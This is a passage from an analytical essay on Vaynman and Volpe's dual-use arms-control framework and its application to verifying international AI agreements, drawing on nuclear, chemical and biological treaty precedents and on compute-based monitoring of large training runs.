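# Vaynman and Volpe's dual-use framework in debates on verifying international AI agreements

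## The framework: distinguishability, integration and the arms control dead zone

Arms control agreements limit the weapons that states may build, hold or use, and verification is how the parties judge whether the others are complying. Verification is harder for dual-use technologies, which have both military and civilian applications, because a state can hide a forbidden weapons programme inside a permitted civilian one. Yet almost all technology is dual use to some degree, and states have still managed to limit missiles, warships and combat aircraft. In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that the prospects for arms control depend on how easily an observer can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and on how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use it. They expect arms control to fail when the uses look alike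 and the technology is widespread in both sectors. They put artificial intelligence in that group, which makes their framework relevant to the debate over verifying international AI agreements.

### The transparency–security trade-off

Vaynman had already worked on the general problem with another political scientist, Andrew Coe. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) point out that a state can dispel a rival's fear of cheating by letting inspectors see enough of its territory, but that this can also endanger the state's security. Someone who checks that a military base holds no banned missiles also learns how to attack the base. An agreement must therefore reveal enough to show compliance without making the inspected state vulnerable. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off.

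They model it as bargaining between a state that may arm in secret and a rival that watches it. In each period, arming costs *k* and succeeds with probability λ. If it does not succeed, monitoring catches the attempt with probability τ. The state will keep to a deal only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ δλ*G* − *k*

Here *S* is what the two sides save by avoiding an arms race or a war, which the rival can offer as a reward for compliance. *G* is the gain from arming successfully, compared with the punishment for getting caught, and δ discounts the future. The bracket on the left is the probability that the rival discovers cheating, either because the new weapon appears or because monitoring exposes the attempt. Better monitoring makes the condition easier to meet, so there is a minimum τ below which no deal holds.

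Sometimes a state can reach that minimum without the other side's cooperation by using national technical means, the diplomatic term for its own intelligence tools, such as satellites. Otherwise the parties need inspections, which raise τ but also improve the rival's prospects in a war. If τ exceeds some maximum, the rival would do better to exploit what it has learned than to keep the bargain. A deal with inspections is possible only if the minimum does not exceed the maximum. If inspections revealed nothing except compliance, there would be no maximum, and a deal would be possible however strong the temptation to cheat.

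Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War shows the trade-off at its worst. The security office that Saddam Hussein assigned to hide weapons programmes also protected him personally, so inspectors who could confirm disarmament could also learn how to overthrow the regime. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing the inspections that might have proved it.

The trade-off can also ease, as it did in the talks that produced the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. The United States first demanded inspections anywhere at any time, then concluded that it could not accept them on its own soil. Part of the solution was a sensor at the exit of a single Soviet missile plant. Coe and Vaynman explain in their online appendix that it could tell a banned SS-20 from a permitted SS-25 by measuring the missile's second stage through the closed canister. Soviet leaders had meanwhile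 decided that inspections would do more to embarrass their generals than to weaken their forces.

### Two properties of a technology

Coe and Vaynman remark that the trade-off should be worse for weapons that resemble civilian goods or sit near other secrets. Vaynman and Volpe develop this point into two variables they can score for any weapon.

Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian uses. The term comes from offence–defence theory, in which states cooperate more readily when they can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. Vaynman and Volpe judge it by four attributes:

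- **Physical properties.** A warship differs from a merchant ship in size, shape and materials.
- **Development pathway.** Some military and civilian products come from the same equipment and techniques, while others need separate production lines.
- **Deployment patterns.** In the 1970s the superpowers kept missiles in underground silos at isolated ranges, and launched civilian rockets from above-ground sites.
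- **Speed of conversion.** The longer it takes to turn a civilian item into a weapon, the more time other states have to notice.

When distinguishability and integration suggest different prospects for arms control, Vaynman and Volpe weigh which matters more for the technology in question. Low distinguishability creates a detection constraint, meaning that it is hard to gather enough information to catch a violation. States can respond by spending more on intelligence or by admitting inspectors. Distinguishability determines how much monitoring they need, but not how dangerous that monitoring will be.

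The danger depends on integration, which is how widely and deeply armed forces and the civilian economy use a technology. Integration has two attributes, both taken from economists' work on general-purpose technologies such as the steam engine. Pervasiveness is the range and depth of a technology's uses. Marginal cost is the cost of each additional unit, and technologies spread further when it is low. Vaynman and Volpe call a technology with few uses niche and one with many ubiquitous. They score military and civilian integration separately because the two can differ. Armies, for example, use artillery in many kinds of operation, but civilians use it for little besides avalanche control.

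High integration makes inspection dangerous, as drones show. An inspector who examines one class of armed drone may find weaknesses that other military drones share. Because forces keep drones in many places and alongside other equipment, the inspector may also learn about systems the agreement doesn't cover. A visit to a civilian drone factory, meant to confirm that it makes no armed drones, exposes production capacity the country would use in a war, which gives an adversary targets for bombing or sabotage. The same visit may reveal trade secrets, such as the design of an advanced power system. Vaynman and Volpe assume that governments worry about their forces first and their economies second. The disclosure constraint, as they call it, is the risk that monitoring reveals secrets outside the agreement's scope, and it applies even to a state that is complying and wants to prove it.

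Scoring each property as high or low gives four combinations, with a hypothesis for each.

| | High distinguishability | Low distinguishability |
|---|---|---|
| **Low integration (niche)** | **Permissive zone (H1).** Best prospects. Technology creates few detection or disclosure problems. *2 cases* | **Detection constraint (H3).** Modest prospects. States accept intrusive inspections over a narrow range of activities. *6 cases* |
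| **High integration (ubiquitous)** | **Disclosure constraint (H4).** Modest prospects. States rely on their own intelligence or restrict inspections. *16 cases* | **Dead zone (H2).** Worst prospects. States need intrusive monitoring but cannot safely accept it. *5 cases* |

In the two mixed cells, states face one severe problem that they can manage. When a niche technology's military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, states can accept inspectors because inspections reveal little other sensitive information. States can often verify limits on a highly integrated technology without inspectors if its military and civilian uses are easy to distinguish. Neither option is available in the dead zone, where the uses are hard to distinguish and the technology is highly integrated.

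### The test

Vaynman and Volpe tested the hypotheses on every technology that states have used as a weapon or weapon platform in the modern era. No accepted list existed, so they compiled one from a published list of military revolutions, economic datasets, US government registers of critical technologies and the texts of arms control agreements from 1816 to 2010, as the article's online appendix describes. They left out technologies that only enable or support weapons. This gave them 24 technologies, five of which changed enough over time to need two entries, for a total of 29 cases.

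Vaynman and Volpe wrote a case study for each case and assigned scores from a codebook. They judged outcomes by whether states had signed or considered a deal, what monitoring it contained, and whether the negotiating record showed that officials worried about detection or disclosure. In their assessment, 23 cases strongly support the theory, one supports it moderately, five are neutral and none contradicts it.

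Most of that support comes from conventional weapons under the disclosure constraint, where the hypothesis concerns the form of agreements. The naval treaties of Washington (1922) and London (1930) limited battleships without providing for inspections, since intelligence services could recognise a warship under construction by its heavy guns and armour. States did sometimes need inspectors for small or mobile weapons, but they restricted their access. The Korean Armistice confined inspection teams to designated ports of entry, and the 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe limited when and where inspectors could go.

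The evidence for the dead zone is thinner. Its five cases are cyber weapons, drones since 2006, motor vehicles, space technology since 1970 and biological weapons since 1953. Only the biological case produced an agreement, and that agreement had no verification provisions. Vaynman and Volpe record that no agreement on motor vehicles exists, but not that states ever considered one. They count this as strong support, although they treat the same outcome as neutral for early firearms and hypersonic vehicles, where other factors made limits unattractive.

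Drawing the boundary of the dead zone also involves judgement. Vaynman and Volpe give chemical weapons and modern biological weapons identical scores (indistinguishable, niche in the military, ubiquitous in the economy), yet place chemical weapons under the detection constraint and biological weapons in the dead zone.

### Rockets and satellites

The most informative cases are technologies whose scores changed, because they allow a comparison between the same two rivals before and after.

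In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles. Long-range rockets had few uses beyond delivering warheads and putting payloads into orbit, but military and civilian rockets looked alike. US intelligence had identified the main Soviet space facilities by 1962, and analysts reported that the space and missile programmes used the same boosters and launch sites. The United States therefore asked to inspect both programmes, the Soviet Union refused, and the talks failed.

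Over the next few years the two kinds of rocket diverged. Space launchers grew larger to lift heavier payloads, and still flew from well-known sites with extensive support facilities. Missiles moved into hardened silos. By 1971 US analysts could easily tell the two apart. In the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) of the 1970s, the United States stopped demanding inspections, and the superpowers agreed to limit intercontinental missiles.

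Vaynman also co-wrote a rival explanation with Coe, which credits the success of SALT to better satellites. Coe and Vaynman note that negotiators switched from limiting missiles to limiting launchers, which satellites could observe reliably. Vaynman and Volpe reply that the 1971 intelligence assessment rested on visible differences between the rockets and had little to do with improved reconnaissance. The two accounts are compatible, since a satellite can verify a limit on silos only if silos look different from civilian launch pads, and that difference doesn't help a state that cannot see it. But because both factors are needed, it is hard to say how much of the change distinguishability caused by itself.

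The 1964 failure also fits poorly with H3, under which niche technology should make inspections tolerable. Coe and Vaynman found that US officials privately disliked their own inspection proposal, partly because it might disclose sensitive details of American warheads. Moscow had a further objection, because a freeze would have locked in its numerical disadvantage. Vaynman and Volpe nonetheless count the episode as strong support because, they argue, states will sometimes fail to find a workable way to monitor indistinguishable technology.

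Space technology moved in the opposite direction. Satellites had few uses in the 1960s, and US intelligence could usually work out what a Soviet one was for. A 1966 report judged that a programme to put bombs in orbit would be extremely hard to conceal. So the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned strategic weapons from orbit without any verification provisions, and Washington relied on national technical means.

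Both scores changed during the 1970s. Space stations and the planned US Space Shuttle could manoeuvre close to other spacecraft, and a vehicle that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. Armed forces came to depend on satellites for surveillance, navigation and precision strikes, while commercial operators sold satellite services to shipping and other industries.

The superpowers then tried and failed three times to limit anti-satellite weapons, in 1978–79, 1981–82 and 1987–89. In the first round, Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked for the ban to cover the Shuttle. The Americans regarded it as civilian, but struggled to devise a way for Moscow to verify that. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that it could not verify a comprehensive ban, because systems built for other missions had inherent anti-satellite capabilities. Inspections might help in principle,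 the administration added, but the information they disclosed could create "an unacceptable risk". This is the dead zone, in which a government needs inspections to verify an agreement but considers the disclosure too risky.

Other scholars blame the end of détente and renewed fears about the nuclear balance. The timing counts against politics as the whole explanation. The first talks stalled before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, and the same two governments signed SALT II that June. They also signed the INF Treaty, with its intrusive inspections, in 1987, the year the third round began. The documents are less conclusive, because a government that did not want a ban had good reason to cite verification as the obstacle, and the memorandum that Vaynman and Volpe quote for the third round dates from January 1985, two years before that round.

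### Other things being equal

Vaynman and Volpe's hypotheses hold other factors equal, including the balance of power, domestic politics and the quality of each side's monitoring tools. They do not claim that technology determines whether states cooperate, and they suggest that the other factors may matter a great deal where technology poses few obstacles, and much less in the dead zone. China, for example, seems unwilling to consider arms control until it catches up with the United States. If it caught up by building intercontinental missiles, the dual-use problem would barely hinder a deal. If the competition were in cyber weapons, verification problems could prevent a deal even when both sides wanted limits.

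In a later book, Vaynman examines one of the factors that the article holds constant. She argues that domestic upheaval, such as a change of leader or social unrest, can make adversaries more willing to sign arms control agreements, including some with intensive verification.

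## The argument that AI treaties cannot be verified, and the comparison with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons

AI is not among Vaynman and Volpe's 29 cases. In the conclusion of their 2023 article, they applied their two properties to AI, whose military uses were still emerging. They restated the argument in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues from the research organisation RAND and Perry World House, a centre at the University of Pennsylvania. In both, they conclude that verification problems will defeat attempts to limit AI, even between rivals who would both gain from restraint.

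### The argument

The argument begins with distinguishability. The features that make an AI system military are in its software, and algorithms that optimise supply chains can also coordinate drone swarms in battle. A monitor therefore could not tell permitted systems from forbidden ones from the outside, and would need access to their inner workings. For foundation models, which are large AI models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks, Vaynman and Volpe expect this to require disclosing algorithms, training data and plans for using the model.

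Giving inspectors that access is dangerous because armed forces and companies integrate AI into many other things. An inspector who learns how one system works may also learn about weapons and products outside the agreement. Vaynman and Volpe expect governments to foresee this and refuse inspections. Without inspections, each side can disguise military work as civilian work and must assume that its rival is doing the same.

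Every step in the argument is a forecast, and Vaynman and Volpe have come to state these forecasts more confidently. In 2023 they wrote that military AI would "likely" be indistinguishable from civilian AI and that states were "likely" to balk at disclosure. In the 2025 chapter they write that the security costs of transparency "inevitably" outweigh the benefits of restraint, although they cite no case of states trying and failing to verify a limit on AI. The most disputable step is the claim that access leads to exposure, which assumes that inspectors cannot confirm compliance without learning a great deal else. Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge in a footnote that other researchers are working on technical ways to avoid this problem.

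They do leave states an alternative, which is to limit behaviour instead of capabilities. Governments would agree on what not to do with AI and watch for the effects, without checking what anyone had built. The cost is that they could respond to a violation only after the damage was done. Vaynman and Volpe think this may be tolerable because it avoids some of the worst detection and disclosure problems. (By 2025 they preferred an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would keep military AI recognisable.)

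Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, describe problems with rules on behaviour, though they do not use the framework. States could agree on how autonomous ships should act near other vessels, because everyone can watch the ships, but they could not check a rule about the role of AI in nuclear command and control. Rules on use can also collapse by accident. At the start of the Second World War, Germany and Britain hoped to spare each other's cities and bombed only military targets. In August 1940 German bombers flew off course and hit central London, Britain bombed Berlin in reply, and the restraint ended. Lamberth and Scharre find that complete bans have generally held up better in war than rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances.

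### Enabling technologies and the limits of the data

Vaynman and Volpe's data exclude technologies that only enable or support weapons, such as microprocessors, electricity, stealth, communications and means of production. Yet they call AI an enabling technology, and in 2025 they compared it to electricity and the internal combustion engine, so AI would not have qualified as a case under their own rule.

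The rule prevents misleading support for the dead-zone hypothesis. Most of the excluded technologies would count as both indistinguishable and highly integrated, and no international agreement limits them, so including them would have seemed to give the hypothesis strong extra support. But Vaynman and Volpe explain that states had little to gain from limiting these technologies and so had little reason to negotiate.

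Vaynman and Volpe do not discuss what this reasoning implies for AI. If the absence of a treaty on electricity is not evidence that verification problems prevent treaties, then the history of enabling technologies cannot show that such problems will prevent one on AI. That conclusion has to be extrapolated from weapons, chiefly from the failed talks on anti-satellite weapons. The extrapolation may be correct, because the logic of detection and disclosure does not require the technology to be a weapon, and inspecting something that improves many weapons could well reveal more than inspecting a single one. But it is a prediction from the theory, not a pattern that Vaynman and Volpe found in their data. AI also differs from electricity in the respect that justified excluding electricity, since some of the people building AI have asked for international oversight.

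The framework could also be applied to individual AI weapons, such as an AI-guided missile or an autonomous drone, rather than to AI as a whole, by analogy with arms control in the industrial era. Leading military powers met more than 15 times between 1868 and 1938 to discuss arms control, according to Lamberth and Scharre. These powers wrote rules for poison gas, exploding bullets, submarines and aircraft, rather than for chemistry or the internal combustion engine, with mixed results. Lamberth and Scharre attribute the failures to how the weapons were used in war, not to difficulty defining them or limiting their civilian counterparts.

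In their 2025 chapter, Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to make existing weapons harder to distinguish from civilian technology unless governments intervene. For instance, a cargo ship with AI navigation could carry missiles without the crew quarters that help identify a warship.

### Nuclear inspections and an "IAEA for AI"

Nuclear, chemical and biological weapons are the usual precedents for AI treaties. Vaynman and Volpe consider the civilian and military uses of the underlying technology hard to distinguish in all three cases, but the treaties on these weapons turned out differently.

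| Technology | Distinguishability | Military integration | Civilian integration | Main treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Low | Low | Low | 1968 treaty, with inspections |
| Chemical | Low | Low | High | 1993 treaty, with inspections |
| Biological (since 1953) | Low | Low | High | 1972 treaty, no verification provisions |
| AI (forecast) | Low | High | High | None |

A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs. American officials had concluded by 1955 that verifying peaceful use would require complete access to nuclear plants. Most states later accepted inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968. Vaynman and Volpe argue that states accepted them because nuclear technology is niche, so an inspector in a nuclear plant learns little about the rest of a country's forces. West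 German officials worried in 1967 that the Soviet Union would use IAEA inspectors for industrial espionage, but they mentioned no security risk beyond the civilian nuclear programme. They also saw an advantage in letting Moscow confirm that West Germany was not building a bomb.

Others think nuclear technology is easier to distinguish than this account suggests. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) describes a sharp line between civil and military nuclear programmes and says AI has no equivalent. It notes that a country can run power reactors without enriching uranium to bomb grade or separating plutonium. The disagreement is partly about what to observe. Vaynman and Volpe stress that the same plant can serve either purpose, but inspectors inside it can measure what it produces. On either view, AI is harder to verify unless monitors can find something comparably specific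 to measure.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has nonetheless called the IAEA a guiding example for AI, and Sam Altman and others at OpenAI have argued for an international agency on the same scale. In their 2025 chapter, Vaynman and Volpe reject an "IAEA for AI" because AI has no counterpart to the isolated nuclear plant. Inspectors who examined a foundation model closely enough to verify its use could learn about much more than the model.

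Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn reject the nuclear model for other reasons in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025). Horowitz, who directs Perry World House, also co-edited the 2025 volume. Horowitz and Kahn do not use Vaynman and Volpe's terms, but their first point, that AI has far more applications than nuclear technology, resembles the point about integration. Nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, while AI can be useful in almost any sector.

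Second, Horowitz and Kahn argue that nobody can control access to AI as states control access to plutonium and enriched uranium. The nearest equivalent is compute, the specialised chips and calculations that AI requires. A few companies dominate the supply of advanced chips, but smugglers have moved large numbers into China, Chinese firms may eventually make their own, and better algorithms reduce the number of chips needed. Finally, even one crude nuclear weapon changes a country's position, whereas the value of AI rises gradually with its performance. Horowitz and Kahn would prefer to build on bodies that set standards for widely available technology, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization.

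Their argument about chips is strongest against non-proliferation, which means keeping a technology from those who lack it. It is weaker against an agreement between states that already have AI and want to check on each other. The United States and the Soviet Union could not deny each other missiles, but they verified limits on them. Smuggling would also be a problem for such an agreement, because a state could hide undeclared chips, but the parties would only need to detect hidden stocks large enough to matter.

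### What the chemical and biological treaties show

Chemical technology is a better test of how much civilian integration matters. The chemical industry supplies much of the economy, and many of its products and plants could serve a weapons programme. In 1993, states nevertheless signed the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows international inspectors into commercial plants as well as military storage sites.

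Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) write in *Governing dual-use technologies* that any member of the treaty can request a challenge inspection of another member, that the inspected state cannot refuse, and that the inspection may begin within 12 hours of notification. A three-quarters majority of the treaty's executive council can stop the inspection.

Vaynman and Volpe report that industry pressed for limits on inspections to protect trade secrets. In the 2025 chapter, they note that American chemical companies also had a reason to take part, since exclusion from regulated markets could have cost them $600 million a year. Civilian integration therefore affected the design of the inspections without preventing them. Syria kept using chemical weapons after joining in 2013, but this was a failure of enforcement more than of detection. The treaty organisation found the violations and suspended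 Syria's rights in 2021, but Russia used its veto at the UN Security Council to protect Syria from further action.

The chemical case counts against any argument that AI is unverifiable merely because companies everywhere use it. Vaynman and Volpe's argument is stronger, because they also expect AI to spread through the armed forces. Chemical weapons belonged to specialised units, and an inspector at a fertiliser plant would learn little about a country's tanks or aircraft. An inspector at an AI company, however, might learn about models that the armed forces use for intelligence, logistics and targeting. How far the chemical precedent applies depends on how much military and commercial AI have in common, and on whether inspectors can examine one without learning about the other.

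Another, simpler explanation for the chemical treaty's success is that chemical weapons have little military value. Lamberth and Scharre argue that arms control works best for weapons that are not especially valuable. Governments have widely denounced chemical weapons, while global nuclear disarmament remains out of reach, even though nuclear weapons cause far more suffering. Lamberth and Scharre attribute the difference to the unique political value of nuclear weapons. A weapon with little military value will usually also have few military uses, so it is hard to tell whether low value or low integration explains the treaty's success. Both explanations are discouraging for AI, which many armed forces expect to be decisive. Lamberth and Scharre add that AI applications may become harder to regulate once forces have integrated them.

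The Biological Weapons Convention shows that a technology's scores in Vaynman and Volpe's framework do not determine the outcome of arms control. Biological technology has the same scores as chemical technology, yet the convention has no formal means of verification. The Soviet Union signed it and then ran a secret biological weapons programme from 1973 to 1991 that employed more than 50,000 people. Western governments learned the programme's extent only when two of its scientists defected, in 1989 and 1992.

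States began studying ways to verify the Biological Weapons Convention in 1991, but the United States rejected a draft protocol in 2001. Wasil and colleagues report that an American ambassador said a violator could still hide significant work in facilities it had no duty to declare, and that the United States also feared the protocol would expose proprietary information. These objections closely match the detection and disclosure constraints. The first is partly technical, since biological agents are microscopic and an ordinary laboratory can work on them. But American negotiators had accepted intrusive inspections of the chemical industry despite similar concerns, which suggests that the properties of the technology were not the only reason for the rejection.

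Wan, Miars and colleagues, in *Trust but Quantify*, favour a political explanation. In a two-day research exercise in April 2026, they scored the verification provisions of 31 agreements from 0 to 100, using measures such as the depth of inspectors' access and whether inspections happen automatically. The biological treaty scored 18.82, while START I, the 1991 agreement on American and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons, scored highest at 58.69. They found that agreements on more dangerous weapons tend to have stronger verification, and attribute exceptions such as the biological treaty to the politics of the negotiations. The ranking supports this explanation only weakly, because it depends on weights they chose and they did not measure political conditions separately. It does show that a treaty on a very dangerous weapon can have little verification.

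### A narrower object for verification

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, asked a narrower question and found the nuclear record more encouraging, reaching what he calls "qualified optimism". He considered only rules on training AI models with very large numbers of specialised chips, to be checked with mechanisms built into the chips. His paper came out in April 2023, before Vaynman and Volpe's article, so he was not replying to them.

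Baker reviewed nonproliferation treaties, American–Soviet and later American–Russian arms limits, and bans on nuclear tests. In each group, the strongest verification system in wide use had no known major failure. Weaker early systems failed. The first comprehensive IAEA agreements focused on facilities that states had declared, and Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all built secret ones. Iraq came close to building a bomb, working in buildings next to sites that inspectors were visiting. After this work was discovered in 1991, the IAEA began using powers it had neglected, and many states agreed to wider access.

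Baker acknowledges that the record has limits as evidence. Few states have tried to cheat the stronger systems, so those systems are largely untested, and a secret programme that succeeded might still be unknown.

He then compares the likely obstacles to an AI treaty with ones that states overcame in the nuclear case:

- **Secrecy.** Governments might have to disclose where their data centres are, but the superpowers told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were. They also let inspectors stand near missiles whose warheads were hidden under soft covers.
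- **Cost.** Baker's rough calculations suggest that inspecting large data centres would cost about the same as nuclear inspections, or less.
- **Lack of precedent.** The strongest nuclear systems grew out of weaker ones. The IAEA at first inspected only research reactors, and the superpowers accepted inspections of medium-range missiles before long-range ones.

All this depends on researchers developing affordable ways to check chips without exposing private data, and on states setting up a limited early system that they can strengthen later. Baker also concedes that governments may accept less costly verification for AI than for nuclear weapons, because they have treated AI security as a lower priority.

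Vaynman and Volpe could answer that the nuclear examples come from a niche technology. A missile base is sensitive, but inspecting it reveals little about the economy, whereas a large data centre may serve many customers and purposes at once. However, their first premise, that military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, is less of a problem for Baker's proposal. One of his sample rules would halt the training of any large model whose ability to carry out cyberattacks passed a set level. Inspectors enforcing it would not have to decide whether the model was military or civilian. They would still need to find the chips and measure the model without exposing other secrets, so the disclosure constraint would remain.

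Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* that it is a category error to treat AI as a class of weapons that states can count and cap. They were writing for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American security think tank. In their example, the same model can do legal work, help with a phishing attack and assist protein research within a single day, with "no inspectable change in inventory". They regard computing time, trained models and engineering talent as equally unsuited to inspections or ceilings. They cite neither Vaynman nor Volpe, but their example concerns low distinguishability and AI's general-purpose nature. They disclose that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, largely wrote the section containing this argument, from a conversation with one of them.

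Much of their case is political and would still apply if monitoring improved. They expect China to sign an agreement and cheat, while American law would hold American companies to it. They point out that other governments knew Germany was violating the Treaty of Versailles and did nothing. Instead of a treaty, they want the United States and its allies to deny China advanced chips and the tools to make them.

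That policy is in tension with their claim about counting, because export controls work only if someone can track where chips go. Dodge and Hochberg themselves describe Chinese organisations seeking access to restricted chips through cloud services, and servers allegedly diverted through Singapore. Governments that can track chips well enough to enforce the controls already have some of the information that a treaty on large-scale training would require.

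## Distinguishability: what a monitor would have to tell apart

Vaynman and Volpe give AI a single low score for distinguishability. The score should vary between the parts of an AI system, as Hickey argued in *The GPT Dilemma* (2024). Hickey, who wrote the paper at OpenAI, applies Vaynman and Volpe's definition to each stage in the life of a foundation model.

### Scores for each stage

| Stage | Component | Distinguishability, according to Hickey |
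|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Algorithms | Very low |
| | Data | Low |
| | Compute | Low to medium |
| Model | Generality, specialist knowledge, uncertainty about abilities | Falls as each increases |
| System | Software | Medium |
| | Information environment | Medium |
| | Military hardware | High |
| Deployment | Specialisation | Rises as civilian and military uses diverge |
| | Spillover | Falls as civilian advances carry over to military uses |

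Algorithms are the hardest to identify as civilian or military. Developers guard the details of their methods, and a finished model is a set of numbers in files small enough to move without detection. Data is slightly easier to tell apart. The huge general datasets that developers use first reveal little about a model's purpose, but the smaller ones they use for fine-tuning, which is further training for a particular task, reveal more. Satellite images of missile launchers, for example, suggest a military purpose. However, fine-tuning takes few resources, so a state can turn a civilian model into a military one late in its development.

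Compute is more distinguishable because it is physical. Training a leading model takes so much electricity, water and cooling that satellites and sensors may detect it, and only one company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. Hickey divides the monitor's task into four questions: where the chips are, whether they are running foundation models, whether they are training a model or running a finished one (inference), and whether the purpose is civilian or military. The last question is the hardest to answer because chips have many legitimate uses, from phones to finance.

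Software gets a middling score because its purpose depends on the user, but the company running it can sometimes identify that user. Military hardware is easier to recognise by its type, testing and deployment. Hickey's example is Aegis, an American missile defence system that works against short- and medium-range missiles. He writes that Vladimir Putin supported its deployment in the Black Sea in 2009 because it would do little against Russian missiles.

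These scores are one person's judgements, made without Vaynman and Volpe's codebook, and some of the reasoning is out of date. In July 2024, Hickey wrote that models had very limited ability to cause harm, that armed forces had barely integrated them, and that every company building frontier models was American. Models have since become far more capable. In their 2025 chapter in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe describe models from the Chinese company DeepSeek as competitive with Western ones. They also note that Anthropic had placed its Claude model in a top-secret government environment by November 2024. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, report that defence contractors have partnered with leading AI companies to build military applications on frontier models. By Hickey's reasoning, these changes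 should lower the scores for models and deployment.

There is similar reason for caution about his view of military chips. He expected armed forces to run even foundation models on older, more durable chips, which would help an observer tell military from civilian computing. He based this on the small, specialised models that forces then used, and made an exception for intelligence analysis and weapons research. If forces now use the same large models as companies, they probably do much of that work on the same kinds of chip.

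Hickey concludes that states should limit weapons platforms, where distinguishability is high, instead of the models themselves. He concedes that inspectors would struggle to confirm which model a weapon was running, because its owner can easily change the software. Limits on platforms would therefore work best when they restrict something visible, such as the number of launchers.

### Military models or large training runs

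A monitor needs an answer to Hickey's last question only under some rules. To enforce a ban on military models, it would have to know who will use a model and for what, possibly before the developers have decided. A rule requiring everyone to declare training runs above a certain size would avoid that question, as Baker's sample rule on cyberattack ability does. The monitor would instead have to tell large runs from small ones, and training from other data-centre work.

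Governments have already written thresholds of this kind into domestic rules, based on the number of arithmetic operations used in training. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) lists two examples. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶.

If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, 10,000 chips perform 4 × 10¹⁸ per second. A run of 10²⁶ operations then takes 2.5 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 290 days. With 100,000 chips, it takes about 29 days.

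| Operations in the run | 1,000 chips | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 29 days | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10²⁵ | 290 days | 29 days | 3 days |
| 10²⁶ | 8 years | 290 days | 29 days |

A developer can use more chips to finish sooner, but at this speed per chip a run of 10²⁶ operations always needs about 2.9 million chip-days. The choice affects how a monitor might find the run. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, assume a peak of about 1,100 watts for one chip's board and its overheads. On that assumption, 10,000 chips would draw up to 11 megawatts and 100,000 chips up to 110. The larger site would be much more conspicuous, but the monitor would have only a month to find it and establish what it was doing, compared with most of a year for the smaller one.

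In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) think satellites could find large data centres by their cooling equipment and heat. A monitor who knew how much energy a site used could also estimate how many operations its chips had performed. They warn that these estimates may be too coarse to catch smaller violations, and that a state could disguise a site or its energy use.

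The scale of activity that a rule covers therefore matters as much as the quality of the sensors. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) confines its proposals to activities that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. This leaves most AI users alone and makes violations large enough to leave several kinds of evidence.

### Telling training from other work

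Energy use alone cannot show that a data centre is training a model, because answering questions from millions of users also takes a lot of power. Commercial cloud companies can often recognise training by the number of chips a customer uses at once. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, doubt that this would work between states, because a government that controls all the chips can divide a large job into pieces that look ordinary.

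The rhythm of power use may be a better clue. During training, thousands of chips calculate together and then exchange results, a cycle that repeats about once a second. Kimpson and colleagues simulated the power use of data centres to test whether a meter outside the operator's control could detect that cycle. When the operator didn't try to hide training, their method detected at least 96% of training runs, with false alarms in 1% of cases. The most effective of the eight concealment methods they tried hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but over a full day they could still detect at least 87% of the runs. In small-scale tests, that method also required roughly twice the compute, or more, to get the same result.

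The data were simulated, and the meter detects a regular cycle rather than training itself, so other work with a similar cycle can set it off. Measurements on real equipment exist for only one chip. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of an Nvidia H200. They distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy from five-second recordings. Training was easiest to recognise when the chip updated the model. A detector prepared for disguised training caught at least 99% of it under three methods of concealment and 48–88% under a fourth. Adding a test for the model update raised detection under the fourth method to at least 98%.

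A monitor could also read the chip's own sensors, as Rahman and Tajdari did in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026). Gargiulo and Kulp report that this method averaged 98.2% accuracy but fell to 42.6% in the hardest case. They add that an operator who controls the software could falsify the readings.

These results suggest that a monitor could tell training from inference more reliably than it could tell a military model from a civilian one. But a threshold agreement would allow small training runs, and the detectors show only that training is happening, not how large the run is. The monitor would also need a count of the chips and a record of how long they ran.

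### A declaration agreement between the United States and China

In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026), the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, applies Vaynman and Volpe's framework to an agreement of this type. He imagines the United States and China promising to declare in advance any training run above a specified amount of computation on covered chips. The agreement would prohibit undeclared runs above that threshold but allow declared ones under monitoring, which would give each side warning of the other's progress without capping it.

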